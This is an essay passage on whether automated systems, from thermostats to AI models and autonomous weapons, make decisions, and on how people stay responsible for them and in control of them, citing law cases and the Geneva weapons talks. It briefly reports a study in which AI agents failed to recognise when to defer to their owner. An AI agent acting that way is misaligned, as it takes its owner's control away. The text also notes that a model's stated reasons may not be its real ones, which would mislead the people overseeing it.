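Philosophers' accounts usually start from reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. The process must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, and there must be at least some circumstances in which those reasons would lead it to produce a different action. If a house fills with gas, there is an excellent reason not to light the furnace, but a thermostat lights it as usual. A driverless car brakes for a child and can give way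 to an ambulance, so it responds to many of the reasons that matter in traffic. But it may not respond to other reasons, and could continue to the office while its passenger is having a heart attack.

The warehouse model can take account of almost anything expressed in words or pictures. If the calendar shows that a cleaner is due at 2 a.m., the model can leave the guard asleep. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), current language models arguably respond to reasons to some degree, because they could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what their users want. The paper adds that a weak form of this capacity is enough, for people as well as for machines.

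In 1971, Harry Frankfurt looked instead at a person's attitude to their own motives. An addict may take a drug because he craves it and also wish that the craving did not move him. Frankfurt held that such a person does not act of his own free will, because the desire he acts on is not the one he wants to act on. He called a creature with no such wishes about its own desires a "wanton". Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. An early version of his definition also required that this reflection be free of manipulation and deception by others.

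The thermostat has no desires to reflect on. The car has goals, such as arriving soon and keeping its distance, but no attitude towards having them, so it is at most a wanton. The warehouse model can criticise its instructions and can write that it would rather lose some stock than trap a person inside. It is still disputed whether the model endorses a value when it does this or only produces the kind of sentence people write when they endorse one.

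Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy* sets an even stricter standard, under which a fully autonomous agent forms its own life plan and revises it in the light of experience. Wheeler also describes Margaret Boden's view that autonomy comes in degrees, increasing as a system's behaviour depends more on its own past experience, on mechanisms it generated itself, and on its ability to reflect on those mechanisms and change them. A model with no memory of earlier alerts would score low for experience, however well it reasons.

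Kant's standard is the strictest. He held that a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on, rather than taking it from desire or someone else's authority. The law must also be one that it could will everyone to follow. Johnson and Noorman cite his distinction between things that behave according to natural law and beings that behave according to their conception of a law. The thermostat follows natural law, as a falling stone does. A car that keeps to the speed limit follows a law that other people passed and programmers coded. The warehouse model can state a principle, assess whether everyone could follow it, and act on the result. A Kantian would still object that the model does this because of its training and instructions. The Kantian would want it to recognise the principle as binding on itself, and there is no agreed test for whether a model does so.

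| Account | Thermostat | Driverless car | General AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without an operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | First two, thanks to its clock | First two; adaptable only if it learns in use | Yes, if it keeps notes |
| Performs the five engineering functions | None | All | All, in some form |
| Responds to reasons | No | Only reasons that bear on traffic | Widely, though some deny that it sees them as reasons |
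| Endorses its own motives | No | No | Disputed |
| Gives itself a moral law | No | No | Probably not, and no agreed test |

### The argument that these systems decide nothing

A sceptic can skip the table and argue as follows.

1. An autonomous decision requires weighing reasons or endorsing ends.
2. A system that matches readings to a rule does neither.
3. Sense-and-respond systems match readings to rules.
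4. They therefore make no autonomous decisions, and the word "autonomous" reports the absence of a human, not the presence of a decider.

For the thermostat and the landmine, this seems right. A vehicle's weight is the only fact about it that could affect whether the mine detonates. Saying that a mine "chooses" its victim, as people sometimes do, adds nothing to saying that the victim was heavy enough.

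Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, extends the argument to language models. In his view, moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. A person who sees a yard and wrongly thinks there is a dog in it is mistaken. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, because the number has meaning only for the people who read it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. They calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. This randomness lets a model give different answers to the same question, but in his view it is no more a choice than a throw of dice is.

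### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's work challenges the second premise. He proposed that people often predict a system best by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them, which he called taking the intentional stance. If this stance predicts a great deal about the system, then in his view the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to discover about whether it does.

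A thermostat can be described as believing the room is cold and wanting it warmer, but its two switching temperatures are enough to predict what it will do. For the car, this kind of description helps with prediction. An observer who says that it slowed because it expected the cyclist to swerve can predict what it will do on other roads, with other cyclists and in other weather. Nobody could predict this from a list of its sensor readings.

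List builds three conditions for free will on this idea. The system must act towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. He thinks a system meets these conditions when they are part of the best explanation of its behaviour. Keshet replies that the intentional stance describes how observers predict a system, and that treating something as if it had beliefs does not make those beliefs meaningful to it. List partly anticipates this reply by suggesting that a successful explanation be treated as evidence of a real capacity, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists.

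List's second condition looks hard for a computer to meet, because a computer's exact state often determines what it does next. List answers that this is true at the level of electronic circuits, but that a description in terms of goals and beliefs omits the circuits and so leaves several actions open. This answer seems too weak on its own, because a loose description of a thermostat ("the room is coolish") also leaves open whether the furnace will light, and only because it omits the exact temperature. List needs his other two conditions, which the thermostat fails, to distinguish a choice from a gap in the description.

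Dennett and List therefore do not challenge the first premise. They make the truth of the second depend on how a particular system works, so it may differ between a car and a mine.

### Systems whose designers cannot predict them

The unpredictability of learned systems, even to their designers, does not answer the sceptic, because a system can be unpredictable without making decisions. A roulette wheel is one example. Wheeler describes Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of birds, in which each bird only keeps from crowding its neighbours, stays near them and matches their speed. The birds form flocks that steer around obstacles, although nobody wrote a rule for flocks and no bird decided to form one. List points out that making decisions does not make behaviour unpredictable either, since people with good reasons for what they do are often easy to predict.

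Learned systems, however, weaken the third premise. In one sense, everything that turns inputs into outputs matches readings to a rule, including a human brain if physics determines what it does. If the sceptic means this, the second premise would imply that people never decide anything. The sceptic therefore needs a narrower sense, in which the rule is a short test that settles the response whatever else is true. The mine follows a rule of that kind, but a driverless car that takes account of the cyclist's wobble, the wet road and the lorry behind does not, even though a computer calculates every step.

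Learning also undermines the common claim that a machine's designers, rather than the machine, made the decision. Tollon reports the view of Deborah Johnson and her co-authors that a machine's range of actions comes directly from its designers' intentions. The designers of a learned detector choose its training examples and its target, but they may never have imagined the image that sets it off. In such a case, it can be true that neither the machine nor any designer chose that response.

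### Models that give reasons and change their plans

Current AI models are the hardest case for the sceptic. Suppose the warehouse model outputs, "I did not call the guard, because a cleaner was due." Engineers can use List's test for what makes a difference to find out whether this reason affected what the model did. They ask whether the model would still have held off calling the guard without the belief that a cleaner was due, and whether the same belief would make it hold off in similar circumstances.

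They could replay the alert 200 times, 100 with the booking in the calendar and 100 without. If the model leaves the guard asleep in 95 of the runs with the booking and 10 of the runs without it, the booking strongly affects its decision. If the figures are 95 and 93, the booking makes little difference, and the model's explanation is probably wrong.

A thermostat would pass this test for temperature, so the engineers need another step to show that the model weighs reasons. They leave the booking in place and add a camera image of a smashed lock. If the model now calls the guard, one consideration has outweighed another. If it also handles combinations that nobody listed in advance, then as far as anyone can tell from its behaviour, it is weighing reasons in the first premise's sense. That premise requires either weighing reasons or endorsing ends, so weighing alone is enough to defeat the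 argument as it stands.

Keshet denies that this is weighing. A reasoning model may write several solutions and pick the most frequent one, but in his view it does not recognise any of them as a reason. He adds that a model may produce the claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a defence of breaking them in another, and that it cannot reconcile the two.

His evidence for this is weaker than his statement of the problem. He describes training as learning to predict the next token, with sampling only once the model is in use. But developers also train reasoning models by having them sample whole attempts at a task and rewarding the successful ones, so these models learn more than how to copy patterns of text. The mechanical nature of each step does not settle the matter either, because each step in a brain may be mechanical too. List quotes Dennett's remark that a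 person is an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. When given both of its statements about promises, a current model can usually identify the conflict and revise one of them.

Keshet's argument about commitment over time is stronger. A model with no memory of yesterday's conversation cannot keep to a view it formed there. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests relevant dimensions of agency, including how rigid an agent's preferences are and how long its goals persist. An owner has good reason to keep both low, since the warehouse model should drop its plan when the owner tells it to. Many of the features that make such a system safe to run also make it a poor example of someone who lives by their own values.

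Some models are also poor at judging when to act alone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied AI agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own. The agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner. A person with this fault would still be making decisions, though often bad ones.

The sceptic can repair the argument by requiring that a system both weigh reasons and endorse ends, or by requiring, as Keshet does, that the reasons mean something to the system itself. Either change would exclude many present models, perhaps all of them. But nobody can check from the outside whether a reason means something to a model, so under the second requirement the sceptic's conclusion would depend on a theory of meaning and mind that philosophers still dispute.

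### What depends on the answer

Philosophers have begun to write about "autonomised harming", in which an algorithm rather than a person determines whether to harm someone and whom. Suppose a driverless car kills a pedestrian who has done nothing wrong. On the usual view, her right not to be harmed corresponds to other people's duty not to harm her, and violating the right means breaching that duty. A car that cannot understand duties has none. If its makers and owner did everything they should have done, it seems to follow that nobody violated her rights.

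One reply treats the pedestrian's death as bad luck, like a lightning strike, but that is hard to accept when people designed the car and put it on the road. Judith Thomson held that a right can be violated without any moral agent to violate it. On that view, the pedestrian could still have been wronged. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder would then violate rights too. Another proposal is to program cars to behave as though they had duties. This may well save lives, but a car that follows moral rules without understanding them still has no duty to anyone.

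Some of these philosophers also argue that people may owe it to one another to leave certain judgements only to good moral judges, who notice what matters morally, can reason about unfamiliar cases, and care about getting the answer right. This is one reason why no decent society would appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. If people do owe one another this, handing those judgements to a machine could be wrong even if the machine made fewer mistakes. The argument applies only where the task calls for moral judgement, so it has some force against using a machine to sentence offenders but almost none against using one to sort recycling.

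Delegation could also seem to change what is permissible. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, even though one death is better than five. If the wrong lies partly in the attitude of someone who would use a man this way, a robot with no attitudes might seem free to push him. The man on the bridge would not accept that justification. One way to avoid this conclusion is to base the rule against pushing him on his right not to be killed, which does not depend on who or what pushes him.

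If the system does not decide, an accident report should not attribute a decision to it. The report should give the trigger condition, the reading that met it, and the names of the people who chose the rule, chose where to use the system, and switched it on. Their earlier choice may or may not amount to a decision about this particular victim. If they chose the rule without foreseeing anything like the victim's case, the result may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should answer though nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

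A system can make decisions, as young children and dogs do, without being to blame for them, and its owner may still be to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes James Moor's grades of machine agent. The lowest grade covers machines that merely have ethical effects. Above it are autopilots with safety built in, then programs that calculate which outcome is best, and finally full ethical agents, such as ordinary adults, who can justify their judgements. A system could make real decisions and still fall well short of the highest grade. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) discusses whether a machine that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Being able to make decisions would not be enough to relieve the designer of responsibility, since employers often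 answer for employees who plainly make their own decisions.

The warehouse owner would then be in much the same position as someone hiring a night guard. A few test readings are enough to check a fixed rule, but she would learn little about the model from them, so she would have to test it on many different cases, including some where it should wake her.

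## Whether a decision made in advance is a human decision

The warehouse owner chose her AI model, tested it and switched it on. If it locks a cleaner in one night, a lawyer may tell her that she made that decision herself months earlier. An advance decision is a choice of rule, place and time, made before the events the rule will act on. On the lawyer's view, it is as much a human decision as pulling a trigger. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes autonomous weapons in similar terms. Planners decide to attack without fixing the time and place of each strike, and sensors and algorithms carry out their decision.

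The argument has three steps.

1. A person chose the rule and set the system running.
2. The rule settles what the system does in every case it meets.
3. So whatever the system does in a particular case, that person decided it.

A decision made in advance can be a human decision. A man who sets a timer to water his garden while he is on holiday has decided to water the garden, even though he is away when the tap opens. But if it is raining when the tap opens, it is odd to say that he decided to water a garden in the rain. He decided that the tap should open at seven every morning. This difference matters when the system fires a gun, though it hardly matters for a garden.

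### Spring guns

A spring gun is a firearm that goes off when somebody touches a wire or opens a door. English landowners once set them against poachers and thieves, and when the guns injured people, courts had to consider decisions made in advance.

In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the defendant, Holbrook, grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth £20, he set a spring gun there. He put up no notice and asked an acquaintance to keep quiet about the gun so that the thief would not stay away. A neighbour's peahen flew into the garden, and a nineteen-year-old named Bird climbed the wall in daylight to fetch it. He called out, got no answer, jumped down and struck a wire. The shot wounded him badly above the knee, and the court held Holbrook liable.

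The court treated the shooting as something Holbrook had done, so it accepted the first step of the argument. But Holbrook had pictured a thief, and his rule, to shoot whoever touched the wire, also covered a youth looking for a bird.

In the Iowa case *Katko v Briney* (1971), the Brineys owned an empty farmhouse that intruders kept breaking into. They boarded up windows and posted no-trespassing signs. Edward Briney then tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to fire when the bedroom door opened. He first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it towards the legs at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and the shot destroyed part of his shinbone. A jury awarded him $30,000, including $10,000 in punitive damages, and the state's supreme court upheld the award. Briney testified that he had not intended to injure anyone, which is hard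 to reconcile with his decision to aim the gun at an intruder's legs.

The court relied on a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under the rule, a person who occupies land may not use a mechanical device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. Since he could not lawfully shoot a man for taking jars, he could not set a gun to do it. The rule would have allowed the shot if Katko had come to murder someone asleep in the bedroom.

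Under this rule, a court judges the owner's decision to set the device by whom it later shoots, so the owner takes the risk that it will shoot someone he had no right to shoot. California's supreme court refused to extend the rule to criminal law in *People v Ceballos* (1974), where a pistol rigged to a garage door had hit a sixteen-year-old in the face. The court objected that guilt would then depend on who happened to come through the door. It also observed that a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while such devices are "without mercy or discretion".

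In all three cases, the human's advance decision was a reason to hold him liable.

### Anti-personnel mines

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and to incapacitate, injure or kill. The ban covers a charge that a soldier connects to a tripwire and leaves, but not the same charge if the soldier watches someone approach and sets it off by hand. Whether the weapon is lawful therefore depends on whether the soldier decides in advance or on the spot, a difference that is unimportant in the three-step argument.

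Governments agreed to the ban mainly because of what mines did to civilians, often years after a war had ended. But that harm came from the delay between laying a mine and its explosion, since a soldier who had to be present for each explosion could not have killed a farmer a decade later.

A milder set of rules, the amended mine protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), limits the delay without banning the weapon. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 such mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 intact after 30 days and up to ten working after 120 days.

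Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five border Russia, which never joined, and their governments said the threat of invasion had grown. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty binds a state that withdraws during a war until the war ends.

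The defence of these withdrawals depends on where the mines are laid. On a fenced and mapped strip of border during an invasion, nearly everyone who steps on a mine will be an enemy soldier, so the army that lays it has a fair idea of whom it is choosing to kill, even though the mine would also go off under a child. This is true only while the fence is intact and the front has not moved.

### A class of targets and a single target

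The weak point in the argument is the move from the second step to the third, because someone can choose a class of cases without choosing each case in it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Aurel Sari (2026), a professor of international law, describes the usual arrangement for such weapons, in which the operator picks a category, such as a certain type of enemy vehicle, and the system searches an area for members of it.

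The laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The ICRC holds that the operator must complete this check before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible. He divides the check into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which person or object is the target. An operator can do much of this in advance for a category of targets. But the duty applies to the specific person or object that the weapon will strike, and nobody knows which one that is before launch.

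The same difficulty affects the rule against disproportionate harm to civilians. An operator cannot weigh the military value of destroying a particular lorry against the danger to people near it until a person or a machine has found the lorry.

One reply is that armies chose targets by category long before they had autonomous weapons. Sari describes how NATO selects targets in stages. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider, analysts propose individual ones, and lawyers and commanders check and rank them, so many people have narrowed the choice before anyone fires. In the last stage, however, the crew confirms that what they are about to hit is the approved target, and an autonomous weapon takes over that stage.

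A better reply is that deciding about a class is as good as deciding about each member when the members don't differ in any way that would change the decision. Missiles flying at a ship are much alike, so a captain who decides to shoot them all down loses nothing by not considering each one. The same isn't true of people who climb a garden wall, because they differ greatly in ways that could change the decision.

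The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to ordinary service. If an operator lawfully listed the bus as a target in the morning, the weapon could kill civilian passengers in the afternoon. A tank or a warship does not change in this way. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and to ban those that target people.

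### Facts that the rule leaves out

The second step of the argument is true of a tripwire in a mechanical sense, since the wire settles whether the gun fires, but it does so only by the facts that the rule mentions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park. The lawmakers had cars in mind and may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. Hart held that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that they have not settled what they want done about an unforeseen case until it arises. If he is right, whoever wrote a rule has made no decision about an unforeseen case, even when the wording covers it.

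A park keeper deciding whether a ban on vehicles covers a toy car can consider what the ban is for, but a mine cannot make that kind of judgment when a wounded soldier crawls over it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Designers could add exceptions for raised hands, a white flag or a rifle on the ground, but a soldier may surrender in a way nobody foresaw.

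A general AI model could do better, because it can interpret a scene that no list describes. Better sensing and judgement may save lives, but they do not make the result more of a human decision made in advance. The more the model interprets, the less the operator had the outcome in mind beforehand. The operator of a tripwire knows exactly what will set it off, though very little about who will. A model told to spare anyone who is surrendering may spare more of the right people, but nobody decided beforehand what it should count as surrender.

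### What changes after activation

A decision that was good when it was made can go out of date. At the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Ireland argued that the longer a system operates and the farther it ranges, the more the operator's assessment of the target degrades (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript).

Suppose an operator studies ten kilometres of road, sees only enemy armour, and launches a weapon that attacks any heavy tracked vehicle. Bulldozers on their way to clear rubble enter this stretch at random, about once every four hours, and stay. The chance that at least one has arrived t hours after the operator looked is

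1 − e^(−t/4)

which comes to 6% after fifteen minutes, 22% after one hour and 78% after six. If the operator limits the weapon to half the road, bulldozers arrive half as often and the one-hour figure drops to 12%. A limit of one strike does nothing to keep bulldozers away, but it means that the weapon can hit only one of them.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), would have states set such limits by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can make on its own. Under the draft, a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should shut itself down. Limiting target types makes the class of targets more uniform, while limiting time and place keeps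 the situation close to the one the operator examined.

Kate Devitt, a philosopher who works on military technology, proposed in 2023 that commanders write "advance control directives". She took the idea from medicine, where people record which treatments they would refuse if they became too ill to say so. A commander would deliberate beforehand and authorise a system to act within stated terms. The directive would apply to events too fast for a person to follow or too slow for anyone to stay alert.

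After an accident, investigators could use such a document to check whether the commander had considered the situation that arose. But the medical comparison makes the proposal look better than it is. A patient's directive concerns her own body, and a doctor who can question its meaning reads it before acting. The person a weapon strikes has not agreed to anything, and there may be nobody to notice that the directive's author never imagined the case.

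The three-step argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than intended. The person who activates a system has decided to accept what it does within certain limits. How far that person also decided on a particular strike depends on how closely the case resembles the ones they had in mind.

### Weapons that fire on sensed conditions

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and Sari notes that more than twenty other states have adopted it. Once the crew has put it in automatic mode, it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit. Phalanx comes closest to justifying the claim that a human decided, because nearly everything that flies low and fast at a warship in battle is a missile, few civilians are nearby, and a sailor who stopped to assess each target might be killed.

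The Phalanx gun still makes mistakes in borderline cases. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody had decided to shoot at the *Missouri*'s decoys, although the gun's firing rule covered them. The better-known errors involving Patriot missiles and the cruiser *Vincennes* mainly concern how people supervise a running system.

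Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks. Israel's Trophy uses radar to detect an approaching rocket, calculates whether it will hit, and fires a burst of small projectiles to destroy it within a fraction of a second. Rockets heading for the tank are another uniform class, but who is standing beside the tank varies, so the crew's most important choice is where to have the system switched on.

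Loitering munitions fly over an area and search for targets. Sari's example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and dives at a match without further human approval. Its operators have chosen a class of target that is nearly always military, but not where the explosion will happen, which could be next to a house.

In Ukraine, a person chooses the target for many drones with AI. The pilot picks a vehicle on the video feed, and software then follows its image over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. When the drone strikes, the pilot's decision is a few seconds old and concerns one vehicle. If the software loses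 that vehicle and settles on another, the machine has chosen the second one, though the strike may look the same from a distance.

That is one reason estimates of how widely armies use autonomous weapons are poor. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems in 2017. Sari writes that armies have so far used automated weapons mainly against objects such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects their use to spread to more kinds of target. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cites a growing number of reports that militaries are testing and deploying autonomous weapons. Anews cautions, however, that public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack. Many systems have both a manual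 and an automatic mode, and the wreckage seldom shows which the crew chose.

The most famous case is disputed for this reason. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating fighters in 2020, and said the weapon had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. The panel described what the munition could do but documented no specific strike without an operator, though many news outlets took the report to describe the first time a machine had found and attacked people by itself. The manufacturer has said that a person must approve each attack. Sari adds that the panel's account, even if correct, does not show that the munition carried out the whole process of selecting a target.

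### The American directive

States that write rules for these weapons have to say which advance decisions count as choosing the target. The US Defense Department does this in Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" once somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Harpy would count as autonomous, and a Ukrainian drone that follows the vehicle its pilot picked would count as semi-autonomous.

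The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department decides what is appropriate. A system must also complete its attacks within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems from that review, including supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack.

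According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, no statute governs the development or use of these weapons, so the Defense Department's rule has become national policy by default. The department can therefore change the policy without a vote in Congress.

### The definition that experts agreed in Geneva

The CCW's expert group worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible international instrument. Delegates disagreed early on about whether a weapon must "identify" its target, as well as select and engage it, to count as autonomous. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that some used the word to mean recognising an object that fits a target profile, while others meant drawing up the profile. Under the second meaning, a weapon would count only if it could write its own profile, which would exclude most or all existing systems.

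The December 2025 draft kept the word "intervention" but ruled out reading it to include rules set in advance. It characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It added that a system still counts when a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)", so a government could not avoid the definition by pointing out that one of its officers had written the rule.

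In March 2026, the group added a second sentence with the opposite effect. By June, Sari reports, the sentence excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan worried that this was a loophole. An army might call every tank in a province a group and claim to have chosen them all. Bangladesh argued that human control should not end with defining a category, and wanted the text to read "a group of specific targets" so that a person would have to determine each one.

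The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept his own word order, "specific group of targets", and addressed the worry by putting an interpretation on record. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of talks, he said the phrase means a group that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the definition still covers the system. The September text therefore keeps the principle of the December draft, with an exception for targets that people have picked out.

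The exception is hard to apply in borderline cases. The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. But whether somebody determined the specific target depends on how a crew used the system. A munition that can search on its own seems to meet both the definition and the exception when a crew launches it at one radar the crew has already found. The chair's explanation also doesn't limit how long a formation remains the one that the attackers identified, which was Ireland's concern.

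The group adopted its non-binding report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but other parts became weaker in the last days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version has no references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and attributes these losses to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing. In another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

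The loss of predictability matters especially for decisions made in advance, because an operator who cannot predict what a weapon will do decides very little by switching it on.

### The case for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much open. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from a preparatory meeting in September, records Austria's warning that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine international law. Bangladesh argued that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them, and that the technology may soon overtake the agreement diplomats have reached. The ICRC adds that weapons built to target people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Its proposed ban would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or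 contact of one or more persons", which nearly repeats the Ottawa Treaty's definition of a mine.

Russia replied at the preparatory meeting that international law already applies in full to these weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war in some respects and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules.

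Türkiye came closest to defending the advance decision. It joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text does not require constant human control at every phase, and does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. This position is reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles. For a weapon that searches for people, it depends on how much of the decision those limits fix in advance, and a state that judges this for itself will be tempted to conclude that the limits are sufficient.

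Opponents of a treaty are right that its absence does not leave a legal vacuum, since the duty to verify targets applies to an autonomous weapon as it does to a rifle. But Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether an operator can fulfil that duty before launch. A treaty could settle the question, while national guidelines would probably settle it differently from country to country.

Support for negotiations grew during 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour in September, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, led by Brazil, formally proposed talks on a binding instrument before the CCW's review conference in November, and that about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United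 States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The CCW works by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block it.

The conference ended early on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on this through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Governments that want a treaty sooner could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single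 state has a veto, but the major military powers could decline to join the resulting treaty, as Russia, China and the United States did with the ban on mines.

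## What it takes for a person to control a running system

Diplomats in Geneva affirmed that the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires human control and judgement, but they did not settle what an operator must be able to do once a weapon is running. Hospitals face the same question about nurses who monitor insulin pumps, and carmakers face it about drivers of cars that steer themselves.

A person controls a running system if she knows what it is doing, understands why, has time to step in, and has the means to stop it. Bode and Watts (2021) set out similar conditions in *Meaning-less Human Control*, based on a study of air defence systems. They argue that operators must understand how the system picks targets and what is happening around them, and must be able to question the machine's output and call off an attack.

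### How each condition can fail alone

Suppose the nurse's screen freezes on a normal reading while the pump keeps changing the dose. She knows the software well, the patient will be safe for another half hour, and the off switch is beside her. But she does not know what the pump is doing, so she has no reason to press the switch.

The warehouse owner can override her AI model but cannot tell whether she should. At 2 a.m. her phone shows that the model has locked every door, and she has time to unlock them from her bed. Unlocking them could let a burglar out, but leaving them locked could trap a cleaner the model has mistaken for one. She can ask the model for its reason, but the reason it gives may not be what affected its choice. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX also lacked an explanation at first, because Boeing had not told them about the software that was pushing the nose down.

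Time can run out even for someone who sees and understands everything. Many of the short-range air defence systems that Bode and Watts catalogued reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. Let n be the time an operator needs to notice a problem, u the time to understand it, a the time to reach the control, and s the time the system takes to stop. She can prevent the response only if

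n + u + a + s < T

where T is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. A sailor who needs two seconds to notice, three to understand, one to reach the switch and another half a second for the gun to stop is too late by half a second. A clearer display that cut u to two seconds would give him back his veto without slowing the gun.

Finally, a soldier may see a farmer walking towards mines that the soldier laid last week. The soldier knows where the mines are and what sets them off, and the farmer won't reach them for ten minutes. But the soldier can only shout a warning, because he cannot switch the mines off.

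A person controls a running system only when all four conditions hold at once. If each holds 90% of the time and they fail independently, the person is in control only about 66% of the time. This is one reason to doubt that a sharp line separates a person on the loop from one out of it. *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference as one of degree, because people monitor and react much more slowly than the machines they supervise.

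### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions describe a person who is present, but philosophers who write about meaningful human control (control good enough to keep people morally responsible) have mostly asked for something broader. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 without defining it closely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave two necessary conditions for it, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility.

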